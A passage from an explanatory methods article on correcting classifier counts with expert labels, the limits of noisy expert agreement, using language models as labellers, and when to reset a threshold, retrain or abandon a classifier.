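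| Flagged, expert says positive | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Flagged, expert says negative | 165 | −2 | −330 |
| Unflagged, not labelled | 9,146 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, expert says negative | 269 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | | 90 |

The value −2 cancels the document's own false flag and those of two others that nobody checked, so it makes no sense for a single document. The corrected count is 90, much closer to the true count of 100 than the raw count of 585. If one of the 269 unflagged documents had turned out to be a miss, it would have raised the corrected count by 35, to 125.

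A researcher comparing groups can use the same values in a regression to guard against false differences like the one between the two epilepsy clinics.

### When the experts make the same mistake

These corrections all assume the expert labels are correct. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated collections of 50,000 documents in which two coders labelled a tenth. Some documents were hard for everyone, so the coders tended to mislabel the same ones. They used DSL with the coders' majority label to estimate an effect whose true size was 1. The estimates were far too low, and none of the 95% intervals in 1,000 runs of each scenario contained the true value. The labelling errors affected a simple count less. Its estimate was off by less than one percentage point on average, but the intervals contained the true value in only 43% to 82%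 of runs.

Agreement between expert coders can't show that they are right. Chew and Williams propose sending a random part of the labelled sample to an adjudicator, a senior expert who gives a final ruling. Documents on which the coders disagreed should be more likely to be selected, but those on which they agreed must have some chance too. The State Department's recheck of its 1997 cables covered only documents on which its coders had disagreed.

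In the settings Chew and Williams tried, labeling 10–20% of the documents and having an adjudicator rule on 10–25% of those worked well. For 10,000 documents, that is 1,000 to 2,000 labels and 100 to 500 rulings. Their method uses the rulings to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's results. It removed nearly all the bias on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments. But they acknowledge that if the adjudicator misreads the guidance, the corrected result will contain the same misreading.

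### Language models as labellers

A language model can label documents cheaply. Graehl estimates that labelling 49,812 texts for the privacy model would cost about $53 at current prices. At one minute per text, a person would need about 830 hours.

The best recent evidence in favour comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who gave 13 language models the same texts and codebooks as the human coders. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average agreement (alpha) was 0.61 among humans and 0.47 to 0.64 between models and humans, leaving out the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 among humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and humans. The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. On the first group of tasks, they agreed with a human coder on about 89% of texts where the other two humans agreed, and on 66% where those two disagreed. Crowd workers did consistently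 worse than the models.

The human standard in this study was low because the coders were the three researchers, doctoral students who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. The result supports replacing a careful non-specialist on political texts, but it is weaker evidence for replacing a doctor or a lawyer.

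Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how such labels affect research findings. They took 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences and 2,361 questions a researcher might ask, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They answered each question with the human labels and again with labels from 18 language models, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

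GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of case gives 31%, compared with 53% for random labels. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 96% led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. This can happen when most of the errors fall in one of the groups being compared.

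GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But size alone helped only moderately, as the error rate fell from 37% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 32% for the one with 70 billion. The comparison is also a little harsh, because many errors occurred where the human result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and a second team of people would reverse some of those results too.

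Choosing among models and prompts can also produce misleading results. Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94% of the questions where the human labels showed no difference, by picking among the combinations they had tested. Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the model and the prompt's wording before they see any results.

Even a small number of expert labels helped prevent false findings. With 100 human labels and no language model, researchers would report a difference for about 10% of the questions where the full set of human labels showed none. That figure was 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Corrections such as DSL also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with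 any method that used a language model.

A language model's error rate on a new source is unknown, as with any other classifier. It can still label most of the documents if experts label a random sample and someone uses that sample to correct the totals. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest running several models and sending people the texts that the models label differently, since those texts tend to reveal gaps in the labeling guidance. These texts are a poor basis for measuring accuracy, because the models may all be wrong on texts they label the same way.

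### Resetting, retraining or abandoning the classifier

The labels also help a user decide what to do with a classifier that has done badly. That decision depends mainly on whether the classifier still ranks positives above negatives on the new documents, and whether experts can agree on the answer from the text alone.

| What the labels show | What to try |
|---|---|
| Good ranking, but too many or too few flags | A new threshold |
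| Poor ranking, though experts agree | Retraining on new labels |
| Experts disagree | Clearer guidance, then new labels |
| The text lacks the information needed | Other data, or no classifier |

Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair, and two studies outside text measured how much it helps. *CalibCause* (2026) tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the graders. On one collection, the model scored 0.746 when its training included images from that collection and 0.524 when it didn't. Using 200 labelled images to reset the four cut-offs between grades recovered 0.07 to 0.09. The same step gained only 0.01 on images from collections the model had trained on. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from correcting for graders at the new site who use different cut-offs, and the rest of the loss needs a different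 fix.

The other study, *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), used a probe to judge whether a model had watched enough of a video to answer a question. In seven tests where prevalence had changed, eight labelled videos were enough to close 93% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". A user should make this comparison before concluding that a repair has worked, because a constant answer can be very accurate when one class is rare. In the 10,000-document example, flagging nothing would be 99% accurate.

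Setting a very strict threshold takes many labels. In that example, restoring 82% precision requires a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Only two of 1,000 labelled negatives would score above the threshold at that rate, so its position would depend on two documents.

Changing the threshold does not help if the scores carry no information. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a test of classifiers that rate the risk of mass shootings, recall and precision for the highest-risk class were both zero on one new source. Both stayed at zero in every run even after the researchers adjusted the scores using the true prevalence of each class, which a real user would not know. They attribute this mainly to information missing from the new source. Retraining on the same incomplete records would probably not help much.

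Retraining is more promising when experts agree, because their agreement suggests that the text contains what the classifier needs. It is also the usual remedy when the meaning of the category has changed. It takes more labels than setting a new threshold, and some must be kept out of training to test the result. For users who only need a count or a similar statistic, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use the same labels both to train a model and to correct its estimates. They found this method consistently more precise than setting aside some of the labels for training.

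It makes sense to abandon the classifier if a language model with written instructions does better on the same labelled sample at an acceptable cost, or if retraining would need more positives than it is practical to find. A user who only wants to know how many documents are positive may not need a better classifier, because they can estimate the number directly from a few hundred well-chosen expert labels.
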